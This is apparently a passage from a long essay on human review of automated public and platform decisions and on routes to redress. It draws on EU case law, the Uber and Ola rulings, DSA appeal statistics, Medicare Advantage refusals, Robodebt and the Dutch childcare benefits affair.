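Airlines send booking data on passengers flying into or out of the European Union to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and with preset criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. Under the directive that created the scheme, a member of staff must examine each match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. A Belgian human rights group challenged the national law that implemented the directive.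 In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) upheld the directive, but only if it is interpreted strictly.

According to European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, which the judges cited, individual review found that the software had wrongly matched at least five in six of the people it identified.

Even good software could have produced this result, because when a program searches for something rare, a tiny error rate can make most of its matches false. Suppose that 100 out of a million passengers deserve a closer look. If a program finds all 100 but also flags one in 2,000 of the others, about 500 of the 600 people it flags will be innocent.

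If the reviewers judged correctly, the Commission's figure means that someone who confirmed every match would have been wrong at least five times in six. The figure does not include suspects the software missed. The judges concluded that the suitability of the whole scheme essentially depends on the human review working properly.

Benefit fraud is more common than terrorism, so the flags in Pellow's city are probably right more often. But even if only one in ten is wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that all forty flags on the official's list were right is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent, so he almost certainly suspended someone who had done nothing wrong.

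The judges therefore set requirements for the review:

- The state must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and the unit must set objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns a possible suspect.
- The unit must not pass on a match if the review leaves no reasonable suspicion, or if there is reason to believe that the result is discriminatory.
- The unit must document its reviews, and it must have the staff and equipment to do them.
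- The authorities that act on a match must take the reviewer's result into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's.

The judgment interprets a directive on air travel, so it does not bind a benefits office, but its reasoning would suit one. An objective criterion for Pellow's official might be "suspend only if something other than the register shows a second adult in the flat, and the claimant has had a chance to explain". This gives him something to verify, whereas a criterion such as "suspend above 80" would only have him apply the program's score.

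The directive also excludes self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention. The judges based this on the directive's requirement that criteria be "pre-determined", and added that reviewing a match may become pointless if nobody can tell why the program produced it. That worry applies only partly to Pellow. An official needs to know how the program reached its result to check its reasoning, but can find out who lives in the flat by phoning her, without understanding the score.

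### What Uber's reviewers did

The deactivations for which the Dutch authority fined Uber in 2026 involved no human. An earlier case, in which Uber accused four drivers of fraud and permanently closed their accounts, was harder because Uber did have reviewers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company told the court that its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information. WageIndicator's *March 2021* records that the two had to be unanimous. The Amsterdam District Court accepted in 2021 that this was human intervention.

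On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or asked for their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the judges also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team in Kraków had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before making the final decision. They found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation quoted in Turner 2023). The decisions were therefore solely automated and breached Article 22.

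Two people can examine a case carefully without calling the driver, so the missing calls do not prove that the team approved everything. But Uber was in the best position to know what its staff had done. It could have supported its account with notes from the three cases, or with the number of flags the team had rejected.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, and the judges found that this made real human intervention plausible enough. That standard is easy to meet. An interview may teach a reviewer something, but a company could also hold a five-minute call after making up its mind. Cases in which an interview had changed the result would be better evidence of real intervention.

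The appeal court ruled against Ola, a taxi app with an Indian parent company, on the same day. Drivers working in the United Kingdom had asked for their data, including their "fraud probability score" and earnings profile, and for an explanation of how the app allocated journeys. In 2021 the district court had already ordered Ola to explain the logic behind automated penalties and deductions from drivers' pay (discussed in Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). Ola's defence was weaker than Uber's, because the appeal judges cited a privacy policy that described automated decisions without human intervention, rather than a team of reviewers. They repeated that oversight must be more than a token act and ordered Ola to give the drivers access, WageIndicator reports.

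The Ola case was mainly about information, but a driver needs that information to find out whether a human did anything. A driver who wins the right to it may still not get it. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the April ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The office around the reviewer

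The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has since published practical guidance on human intervention, which it announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The draft for public comment, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), starts from the European guidelines. The Dutch guidance covers the technology, the work process and the organisation's governance as well as the individual reviewer. A capable official may still fail if the screen shows forty scores and no files, or if a manager expects the list back by noon.

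The same authority had applied the idea to programs like the one in Pellow's city. In its advice of October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may use automated risk selection without a specific law if a person then assesses, with meaningful intervention, whether the selection should have consequences. The public body must first investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination, then check for it again periodically. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later applied these conditions in a letter to the Dutch tax administration. Under this advice, Pellow's city could let the program put her on a list, but a person would have to assess each of the forty selections before the city acted on it.

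The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that several common beliefs about human supervisors are too optimistic. It warns that adding a person to a process does not by itself make it safe.

Time is one example. If the official starts at nine and finishes at noon, he has four and a half minutes for each of his forty claims. If a proper review takes two hours, all forty would take him eighty hours, or two working weeks. A city that wants real reviews has to hire more officials or flag fewer people.

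### Three kinds of error

Even a good reviewer with plenty of time can correct only some errors.

| Error | Example | What would reveal it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The register still lists Pellow's son | His new lease | The caseworker, with the registry |
| Wrong application of the rule | The son does live there, but the office overlooks an exemption for students | The benefit rules and his proof of enrolment | The caseworker |
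| Faulty or unlawful model | The program adds 15 points for living in a certain district | The results for many claimants | The analysts and managers responsible for the program, or a court |

Ordinary caseworkers routinely deal with wrong data and misapplied rules. The evidence concerns one person, who often has it at home, and the caseworker can correct the decision without changing the program.

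A faulty model is different because the file may contain no mistake. Suppose the program flags 400 people in Pellow's district and 400 elsewhere, and investigators find 40 cheats in the district and 160 elsewhere. Nine in ten flags in the district are then wrong, compared with six in ten elsewhere, so the extra 15 points look unjustified. If most people in the district belong to one ethnic minority, the extra points may also be unlawful. But a caseworker who reads Pellow's file sees only one of these 800 cases, with the correct address, the correct income and a score of 84.

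After a few months she might notice a pattern, for instance that nearly all the honest people on her lists live in the same few streets. Even then, she can restore Pellow's benefit but cannot remove the 15 points, so the program will flag the neighbours next month. An official in Colorado would have had the same difficulty with the incorrect rules in that state's benefits system.

In *Ligue des droits humains*, the judges rather ambitiously require review criteria that let staff verify that the preset criteria and databases do not discriminate. Nobody can verify that from a single match, so the unit would have to give its reviewers figures on how different groups fare. The judges also require the unit to revise its criteria regularly in the light of experience, to reduce the number of false matches. This requirement is easier to meet, and reviewers' reports are an obvious source of that experience.

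### A proper review of Pellow's case

A review that met these conditions might go as follows:

1. **Pause the sanction.** The reviewer restarts the payment until she has decided. If this takes two weeks and Pellow turns out to have cheated, the city has to recover about €300. If the city does not pay in the meantime, an honest claimant may miss her rent.
2. **Obtain the file.** She gets the claim form, the tax records and the register entry, including the date of its last update. A colleague removes the score and the list of factors behind it.
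3. **Hear the claimant.** She tells Pellow that the register shows a second adult and asks who lives in the flat. Pellow explains that her son moved out in March and sends the lease.
4. **Decide before seeing the score.** She writes down her provisional conclusion, that Pellow lives alone and is entitled to €600 a month.
5. **Compare.** She now looks at the score and its factors. The 84 rests on the mismatch with the register, which the lease explains. If the program had also found someone else's income taxed at the address, she would have to ask Pellow about it before deciding.
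6. **Give reasons.** Her letter names the evidence, the error in the register and the part that the program played.
7. **Correct.** She confirms the payment, has any arrears paid and asks the registry to amend its entry. Until it does, she marks the claim so that the program does not flag it again for the same reason.
8. **Report the fault.** She records a false match and its cause, and tells the people who run the program. If thirty such reports arrive in a month, they can see that the registry has a backlog.

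No single law requires all eight steps. The full file and the hearing follow from the European guidelines and the Uber judgment, and the records follow from *Ligue des droits humains*. Legislators most often leave out the pause.

Step 4 is a precaution against automation bias. A reviewer who has already seen a score of 84 may read an ambiguous file as suspicious. If she writes down her own view before seeing the score, she has to find a reason to change it. She still knows that the program flagged Pellow, but not whether the score was 81 or 99, or which fact raised it. Hiding the score permanently would be a mistake, since it may reflect something she missed.

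### A fresh decision or a check for obvious error

All this assumes that the reviewer decides the case again. She could instead ask whether the first official made an obvious mistake on the information he had. The register listed two adults and the score of 84 was above the threshold of 80, so she would find no obvious mistake and uphold the suspension. If she decided the case again with the same file, she would ask whether Pellow lives alone, see from the lease that this is true, and lift the suspension.

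A deferential check is sometimes reasonable. Appeal judges often defer to a trial judge's view of a witness because the trial judge heard the witness speak and they have only a transcript. If the first official had visited Pellow's flat and found a second adult's clothes, a reviewer who had not been there would have good reason to defer to his findings. But he never opened her file, so he made no findings for a reviewer to defer to.

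The program calculated the 84 without the lease that Pellow is now offering as evidence. The reviewer therefore has a reason not to defer to the program, even if the city argues that it may be right more often than city officials are.

The European guidelines call for a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including what the claimant has added. They do not use the term "fresh decision", but a reviewer who looked only for obvious mistakes could hardly meet that standard. The European Court of Human Rights has likewise found a remedy ineffective where the judges did not examine the merits. Colorado's draft rules are more lenient, under which a shop that refuses someone a credit card need only check that its system worked properly.

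An office with thousands of complaints may not have time to make a fresh decision in every case. It could use the quick check to grant complaints where the mistake is obvious, and require a fresh decision before rejecting any.

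## Where can a person seek redress, and how many do?

Joan Pellow complained to her city and then appealed to a tribunal. She could also have gone to an ombudsman or a regulator and, if the national courts had not given her redress, to the European Court of Human Rights. The AI treaty requires a way to complain to a competent authority, but it sets up no new body to hear complaints. If an online platform removes someone's posts or account, they can also take the dispute to an out-of-court body.

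| Route | What it can do | Cost to the person | Is the result binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the deploying body | Change the decision, pay arrears, correct data | Usually nothing | Yes, if the complaint succeeds |
| Ombudsman | Recommend a correction, an apology or a payment | Nothing | Usually not |
| Data protection authority | Order a correction, stop the processing, impose a fine | Nothing | Yes, subject to appeal |
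| Authority under the AI Act | Require changes to a system, impose penalties | Nothing | Yes, but the person cannot insist on any measure |
| Out-of-court body, for online platforms | Find that a removal or suspension was unjustified | Nothing or a small fee | No |
| Tribunal or court | Annul the decision, order payment, award damages | From nothing to thousands of euros | Yes |
| European Court of Human Rights | Find a violation, award compensation | No court fee | Yes, on the state |

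### The deploying body, the ombudsman and the regulators

A complaint to the deploying body can be the fastest remedy, because the city holds the file and could restart Pellow's payment the same day, but it is also the least independent. In many countries a claimant must complain before she can go to a tribunal, so if Pellow misses the thirty-day deadline for complaints, she may lose the right to do either.

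An ombudsman investigates poor administration, and confirming forty suspensions without opening a file would surely count. The investigation can also cover the other thirty-nine claimants, even if none of them has complained. But most ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy, and Pellow could not enforce the recommendation if the city ignored it.

A data protection authority can give binding orders. Pellow could complain that the city used inaccurate data about her, and the authority could order a correction and fine the city. The authority could not award her the €3,000, because her entitlement comes from benefits law. The authority may also be slow. In the SCHUFA case, the commissioner in Hesse took twenty months to reject OQ's complaint.

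Article 85 of the EU's AI Act also lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI systems. This includes organisations that the system has never affected. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can inspect data sets and source code, request corrective measures and impose penalties. An authority could therefore discover that a fraud program adds 15 points for living in a certain district, which no caseworker could see from Pellow's file.

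However, the authority does not have to decide her case. Under the article, reproduced in EdLaw's *Remedies and penalties*, complaints "shall be taken into account" in market surveillance. AKOS's *Obligations regarding other AI systems* describes the right in the same limited terms. *Recital 170* of the act's preamble, published by the European Commission, gives as a reason that Union and national law "already provide effective remedies". That is true of a benefit claimant who can appeal to a tribunal, but much less so of a rejected job applicant, who usually has nowhere to appeal.

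Some complainants would also struggle to find the right authority. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the act, found that only nine of the 27 member states had designated both of the required national authorities by 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and six had designated neither. Even complainants who found the right authority would have little to allege for now, since most duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

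The European Commission's AI Office accepts complaints through an online form, described in the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. Complainants must give their names, and the form covers only systems that the AI Office alone supervises. According to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, these are mainly systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems inside very large platforms and search engines. A program that a city's analysts built falls outside both groups.

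### Complaints against online platforms

Platforms remove millions of posts and suspend millions of accounts, often automatically, and a removal can interfere with freedom of expression. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, gives users two ways to object without going to court. One is the free complaints system that Article 20 requires platforms to keep open to users for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the answers to complaints, and platforms may not rely solely on automated means to produce them. Users therefore have an explicit right to some human involvement in the review, a right that negotiators removed from the AI treaty.

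Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The number of appeals is probably high largely because an appeal on a platform takes a few clicks, but such a short process may leave little room for evidence. In October 2025, the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain or support their appeals. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) notes that platforms risk fines of up to 6 per cent of their global revenue for such failings.

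The platforms' records do not reliably show what share of all removals the 165 million appeals represent. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the eight largest social media platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the Commission's public database of moderation decisions and found substantial inconsistencies at all eight. YouTube reported almost 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against user content under its terms, but the database contained only 170,000. A share calculated from the database would be about 176 times as high as one calculated from YouTube's report. The records also do not reliably show how many of the decisions were automated. TikTok labelled 91 per cent of its database entries as fully automated and X labelled almost none, although X made its supposedly manual decisions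 implausibly fast.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body under Article 21, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The platform pays the costs, and the user usually pays nothing, though a Hungarian body charges a small fee. These bodies' decisions do not bind the platform, which only has to engage with the process in good faith.

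One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and took 65 days on average to decide. It made some 10,300 decisions but saw the content in only 2,907 of them, and it disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of those, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In the other 7,378, the platform did not hand over the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Including these defaults would raise users' success rate to 88 per cent, but they involved no judgment about whether the platform was right.

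Most of the cases the centre reviewed also came from people who wanted a platform to remove someone else's content. The rate was 52 per cent for users who had lost their own posts, in just under 600 cases, and 35 per cent for suspended accounts. Platforms supplied the material on suspended accounts so rarely that the centre could review fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases. A suspended user will therefore most likely receive a default decision in her favour, but may not get her account back.

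How much a favourable decision helps a complainant depends on the platform. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report figures from User Rights, a Berlin settlement body that employs two of them. Complainants ultimately got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok and 53 per cent against LinkedIn, but in fewer than 7 per cent against Meta's platforms. User Rights has an interest in showing that its work is needed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference between companies.

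### Tribunals, courts and Strasbourg

A tribunal or court can annul the decision and order the city to pay, which most of the other bodies cannot do. Some can also order the city to keep paying until they decide. Costs vary widely. British benefits tribunals charge no fee and people often appear without a lawyer, while a civil court may charge a fee and order a losing claimant to pay the other side's costs. If a lawyer charges €200 an hour and needs ten hours, the bill is €2,000. Pellow might pay that to recover €3,000 if she had to, but few people would pay it over a phone contract like CK's.

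After the last national decision, Pellow has four months to apply to the European Court of Human Rights. She pays no fee and does not need a lawyer to apply. If the judges find that the state violated the Convention, they can award her compensation, but they cannot annul the suspension. The state must comply with the judgment. The court hears complaints only against states, so a rejected borrower cannot sue her bank there, although she can argue that her country failed to protect her from it.

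### How many wrong decisions these routes correct

A wrong decision is corrected through a complaint only if the person notices it, contests it and wins. The share of wrong decisions that complaints correct is therefore

corrected = noticed × contested × reversed

where each share refers to the people left from the step before. Suppose a city takes 5,000 wrong decisions in a year. If 60 per cent of the people affected notice the mistake, 3,000 remain. If 12 per cent of those contest it, 360 remain, and if 80 per cent of those win, the city corrects 288 decisions. That is 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.0576, or about 6 per cent. The other 4,712 people live with a wrong decision, unless the city finds the mistakes itself.

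The formula also shows where an improvement would matter. If reviewers reversed every wrong decision that reached them, corrections would rise only from 288 to 360. If instead everyone noticed the mistake, there would be 480 corrections, and if the only change were that half of those who noticed complained, there would be 1,200. Review is already the step that works best, so a city that spent its whole budget on better training for complaints officials would leave the weaker steps unchanged.

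*Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes contesting a decision as a similar chain, in which a failure at any stage blocks the rest. It argues that research and regulation focus too much on opacity and too little on access to evidence, a forum and a remedy. The numbers here partly support this argument. Better explanations should help people notice mistakes and may persuade more of them to contest decisions, but they don't help someone who has nowhere to appeal.

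### Medicare Advantage refusals

The best-known real-world figures come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for older and some disabled people. Patients need their insurer's approval before many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed their decision in 80.7 per cent of those appeals.

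Appeals changed about 380,000 refusals, or 9 per cent of all refusals. This is not the percentage the formula would give, which cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many of the 4.1 million refusals were wrong. The insurers upheld about 90,000 refusals on appeal, and nobody appealed the remaining 3.6 million. If the insurers judged the appeals correctly, between 380,000 and 4 million refusals were wrong.

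Insurers use AI in some reviews, but the figures also do not separate refusals that involved AI from those that a nurse or doctor decided alone. KFF points out that some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary paperwork. In those cases, a later approval does not necessarily mean that the refusal was a mistake, although the patient still had to wait.

### What a high reversal rate shows

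It is tempting to read the 80.7 per cent as meaning that four in five refusals were wrong. But the people who appeal are not a random sample. A patient whose doctor is sure that she qualifies is more likely to appeal than one who suspected from the start that the insurer would say no. Two imaginary insurers show how much this can matter:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
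| Wrong refusals | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 900 | 912 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 240 | 228 |
| Share of all refusals appealed | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Share of appeals that succeed, if reviewers make no mistakes | 79% | 80% |

Two insurers could publish almost identical figures even if insurer B made four times as many mistakes as insurer A. This could happen if 45 per cent of the patients A wrongly refused appealed, but only 3 per cent of its other refused patients did, while all the patients B refused were equally likely to appeal.

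The real data contain hints of this selection. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, patients and providers appealed 19.6 per cent of refusals of ambulance transport in 2022 and won 26.3 per cent of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5 per cent of refusals and won 63.9 per cent of the time, perhaps because only those with excellent cases appealed. But the pattern does not hold everywhere. Among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had the lowest share of refusals appealed, 1.6 per cent, and also the lowest share of appeals that led to a reversal, 51 per cent.

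Successful appeals can still establish a minimum number of wrong decisions. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, point out that each genuine reversal corrects one wrong decision, so there must be at least as many wrong decisions as genuine reversals. This minimum holds however users choose which decisions to appeal, though that selection makes it less informative. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3 per cent of its removals are wrong, removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. At least 4.7 per cent of the removals were wrong, so the platform has broken its promise unless it can show that more than 36 per cent of the reversals corrected no mistake, for instance because it restored the posts as a goodwill gesture. A low number of reversals does not show that few decisions were wrong, since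 users may simply not have appealed.

Agarwal and colleagues' minimum holds only if the second reviewer had the same evidence as the first, so the tribunal's ruling in favour of Pellow would not count. That restriction makes sense for judging how well an official or a program handled the file, but less sense for counting people who got a wrong result, since Pellow lived alone whether or not the city had the lease.

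### What individual complaints miss

Some people never learn that a system affected them. A job seeker receives no notice when a program doesn't show them an advertisement, and a family on a secret list of fraud risks may notice only that inspectors keep calling. The first share in the formula is zero for these people, so the quality of the tribunal makes no difference to them.

Other people know that an automated decision has affected them but can do little about it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) notes that contesting a decision often takes legal, technical and organisational resources that affected people lack, and recommends complaint templates, accessible auditing tools and collective action. Templates are cheap to produce and would probably bring in more complaints about factual errors, but they would not help anyone prove that a secret model gives a factor too much weight.

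Individual complaints are also a poor way to correct an error that affects thousands of people. If one faulty rule caused all 5,000 wrong decisions in the example, 288 people would win, but the rule would produce new mistakes the following month. The city could even benefit from paying the 288 quickly, because claimants who have their money back have little reason to go on to a court that might find the rule unlawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for years while individual debtors won at a tribunal.

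### SyRI: redress against a whole system

A court challenge to the system itself can succeed, as the Dutch SyRI case shows. SyRI (System Risk Indication) let Dutch authorities link data about residents and flag people for investigation into benefit, allowance and tax fraud. A group of civil society organisations and two individuals sued the state, and The Hague District Court ruled in their favour on 5 February 2020. According to the court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the legislation breached Article 8 of the convention, which protects private life.

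The judges in The Hague accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found the legislation too opaque and too hard to verify. The state had kept the risk model secret, even from them, and so could not show that its safeguards were adequate. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis had lost out from secrecy because he could not show that his score was wrong. The difference lies largely in what each side had to prove. Loomis was challenging his own sentence, whereas the Dutch government had to justify interfering with the private lives of everyone whose data it might link.

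The organisations could sue without finding a person whom SyRI had wrongly flagged. Finding one would have been difficult because the authorities did not routinely tell people they had been flagged. The court declared the central provisions non-binding, so the ruling protected even people who had never heard of SyRI. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the government did not appeal and that Rotterdam and other cities had already stopped using the system in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

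The judgment awarded no compensation and reopened no past investigations. A similar ruling against the law behind Pellow's program would protect future claimants, but she would still need her own appeal to recover the €3,000. Her city could also argue that its program is less intrusive than SyRI because it uses only three sources of data.

### Collective actions and damages

A collective action can combine a ruling on the system with compensation for the people it harmed. If a bank's secret formula costs 5,000 borrowers €200 each, none of them would sensibly sue alone, but their combined loss of €1 million would justify hiring a lawyer and an expert.

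Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain, sue and, where national law allows, claim compensation on their behalf. Member states may also let organisations complain and sue without this authorisation, but not claim compensation. A 2020 directive lets approved organisations ask courts to stop unlawful practices by businesses and order redress for consumers, including for breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act. States decide whether consumers must opt in to an action or are included unless they opt out, which matters because people who have not noticed the harm will not opt in. The directive applies to traders, so it would probably not help anyone challenge a city's benefits office.

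Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for financial and non-financial damage from a breach. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), a man was upset that the Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to infer his political leanings. The CJEU held that a breach alone does not entitle a person to compensation, so he had to prove damage and a causal link to the breach. But it held that national courts may not refuse compensation for non-financial damage merely because the damage is not serious enough.

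Pellow could use this rule to claim compensation for overdraft fees or five months of distress. She would have to show that the city broke the GDPR, for example by relying on inaccurate data or automating the decision unlawfully, and that this caused her losses. The city could avoid liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible.

Outside data protection law, proving the cause is harder. The Commission planned to make it easier with its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Business groups had argued that the proposal overlapped with the Union's new rules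 on defective products, which cover software and which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. But those rules compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a refused loan or a stopped benefit. A rejected applicant who cannot rely on the GDPR must therefore prove fault and causation under national law, usually without having seen the system.

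## Why did redress fail in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan?

In the 2010s, public authorities in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan used computer systems to help recover benefits, and wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. People could object and then appeal to an independent body, as Joan Pellow did, and many who appealed won. But the authorities kept using the same methods for almost two years in Michigan and much longer in Australia and the Netherlands.

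### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. A claimant's benefit depends on her earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only the total that an employer had paid her over a longer period. The system divided that total evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with the income she had reported.

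Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops work and claims a benefit for the next 13. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, she seems to have received A$175 too much in each of her 13 fortnights on the benefit, or A$2,275 in all. The department usually added a 10 per cent "recovery fee", so it would demand A$2,502.50 from her, although she owes nothing.

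Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits have incomes that vary. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness at the later public inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that students were particularly exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the most suspicious files by hand and often asked the employer for details. Under the new scheme, the department told people about the discrepancy and left them to disprove it. If they did not answer, or their answer did not satisfy the department, it charged them the averaged amount. The checks went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so the student might have to find payslips from a café that had closed years earlier. The department could still get wage records from employers but had stopped doing so, according to *Mechanisms in the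 ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a lecture by the judge who headed the appeals tribunal.

The department unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The department deducted money from later benefits, seized tax refunds and took money from bank accounts.

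### 431 rulings that nobody published

Anyone who received a demand could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for free. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 first-level decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. In March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, held that averaged income could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to address specific legal questions. The department did not attend, and its written submissions did not consider whether averaging was lawful.

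The department's lawyers found no grounds for challenging Carney's decision. But the department treated it as settling only that person's debt and went on averaging everyone else's income, arguing that not every tribunal member rejected the method. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other debtors could not cite them, and the department did not mention them in later cases. An appeal to the second level would have led to a public ruling. An internal recommendation in May 2018 was not to appeal, because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

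This was a rational way to protect an unlawful scheme. By accepting a defeat the department lost one debt, whereas by appealing it could have lost them all. The number of cases also put little pressure on the department, since even the 431 and the 114 together amount to one decision for every 800 people who received a demand. If the department believed that Carney was wrong, it could have asked a court to say so. The judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement made the same point in 2021, in a passage quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024).

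The ombudsman did not stop the scheme either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2019 follow-up report, *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising*, noted that the department now reduced or cancelled about 8 per cent of debts after people contacted it, compared with 16 per cent before the first report in 2017. The new rate was similar to that for the department's other debt collection. But it measured how many people managed to disprove a debt, when the department should have had to prove it. A debt based only on averaging had no legal basis, whether or not the person could find their payslips.

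Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of calculating overpayments would not change. The package was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

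### Two settlements

In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA. A class action that began the same month ended in 2021 with a settlement of about A$112 million, in addition to the repayment of debts.

The royal commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants used them to reopen the settlement, arguing that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025, and the Federal Court of Australia approved it on 23 June 2026. The new settlement provides A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

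If the student repaid her false debt, she can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any loss, and should receive it by February 2027. If she lost her home or became ill because of Robodebt, she can instead submit evidence and ask for more, up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, but these payments may take until July 2028. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a relative died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

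SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered by the time of the approval, fewer than three in ten of those who had received an unlawful demand. The first settlement had not required registration. People who have moved house, or who dread letters from the benefits agency, may miss an offer of compensation for the same reason they missed the original demand.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

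The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, and the parents pay the rest. For years the benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen, read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share lost the whole benefit. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €9,000. If she could prove only €900 of her €1,000 share, she had to repay the whole €9,000. A proportionate rule would have made her repay about €90.

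Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The office could also label a parent as having acted with "intent or gross negligence" and then refuse them a personal repayment plan. It sometimes applied this label automatically to any parent whose debt exceeded a certain amount. A missing receipt for €100 could therefore lead to a debt of €9,000, the size of which could then count as evidence that the parent was dishonest.

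Many accounts of the affair concentrate on an algorithm, a risk model that scored new applications and changes each month from April 2013 to November 2019. The office sent those with the highest scores to its staff. The model did not decide any claim. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found the model's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed fines of €2.75 million. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) treats the model as a central part of the scandal.

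Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) examines how much difference the model made. The model had selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit and the rest for housing benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. The investigators compared 600 of the childcare files with 600 that the office had selected simply because the parents received large amounts, and found that officials had not treated the model's selections more harshly. Each sample included some parents chosen because they were known victims of the affair. Among the other 500 in each, the state had since recognised 146 parents as victims in the model's sample and 145 in the comparison sample.

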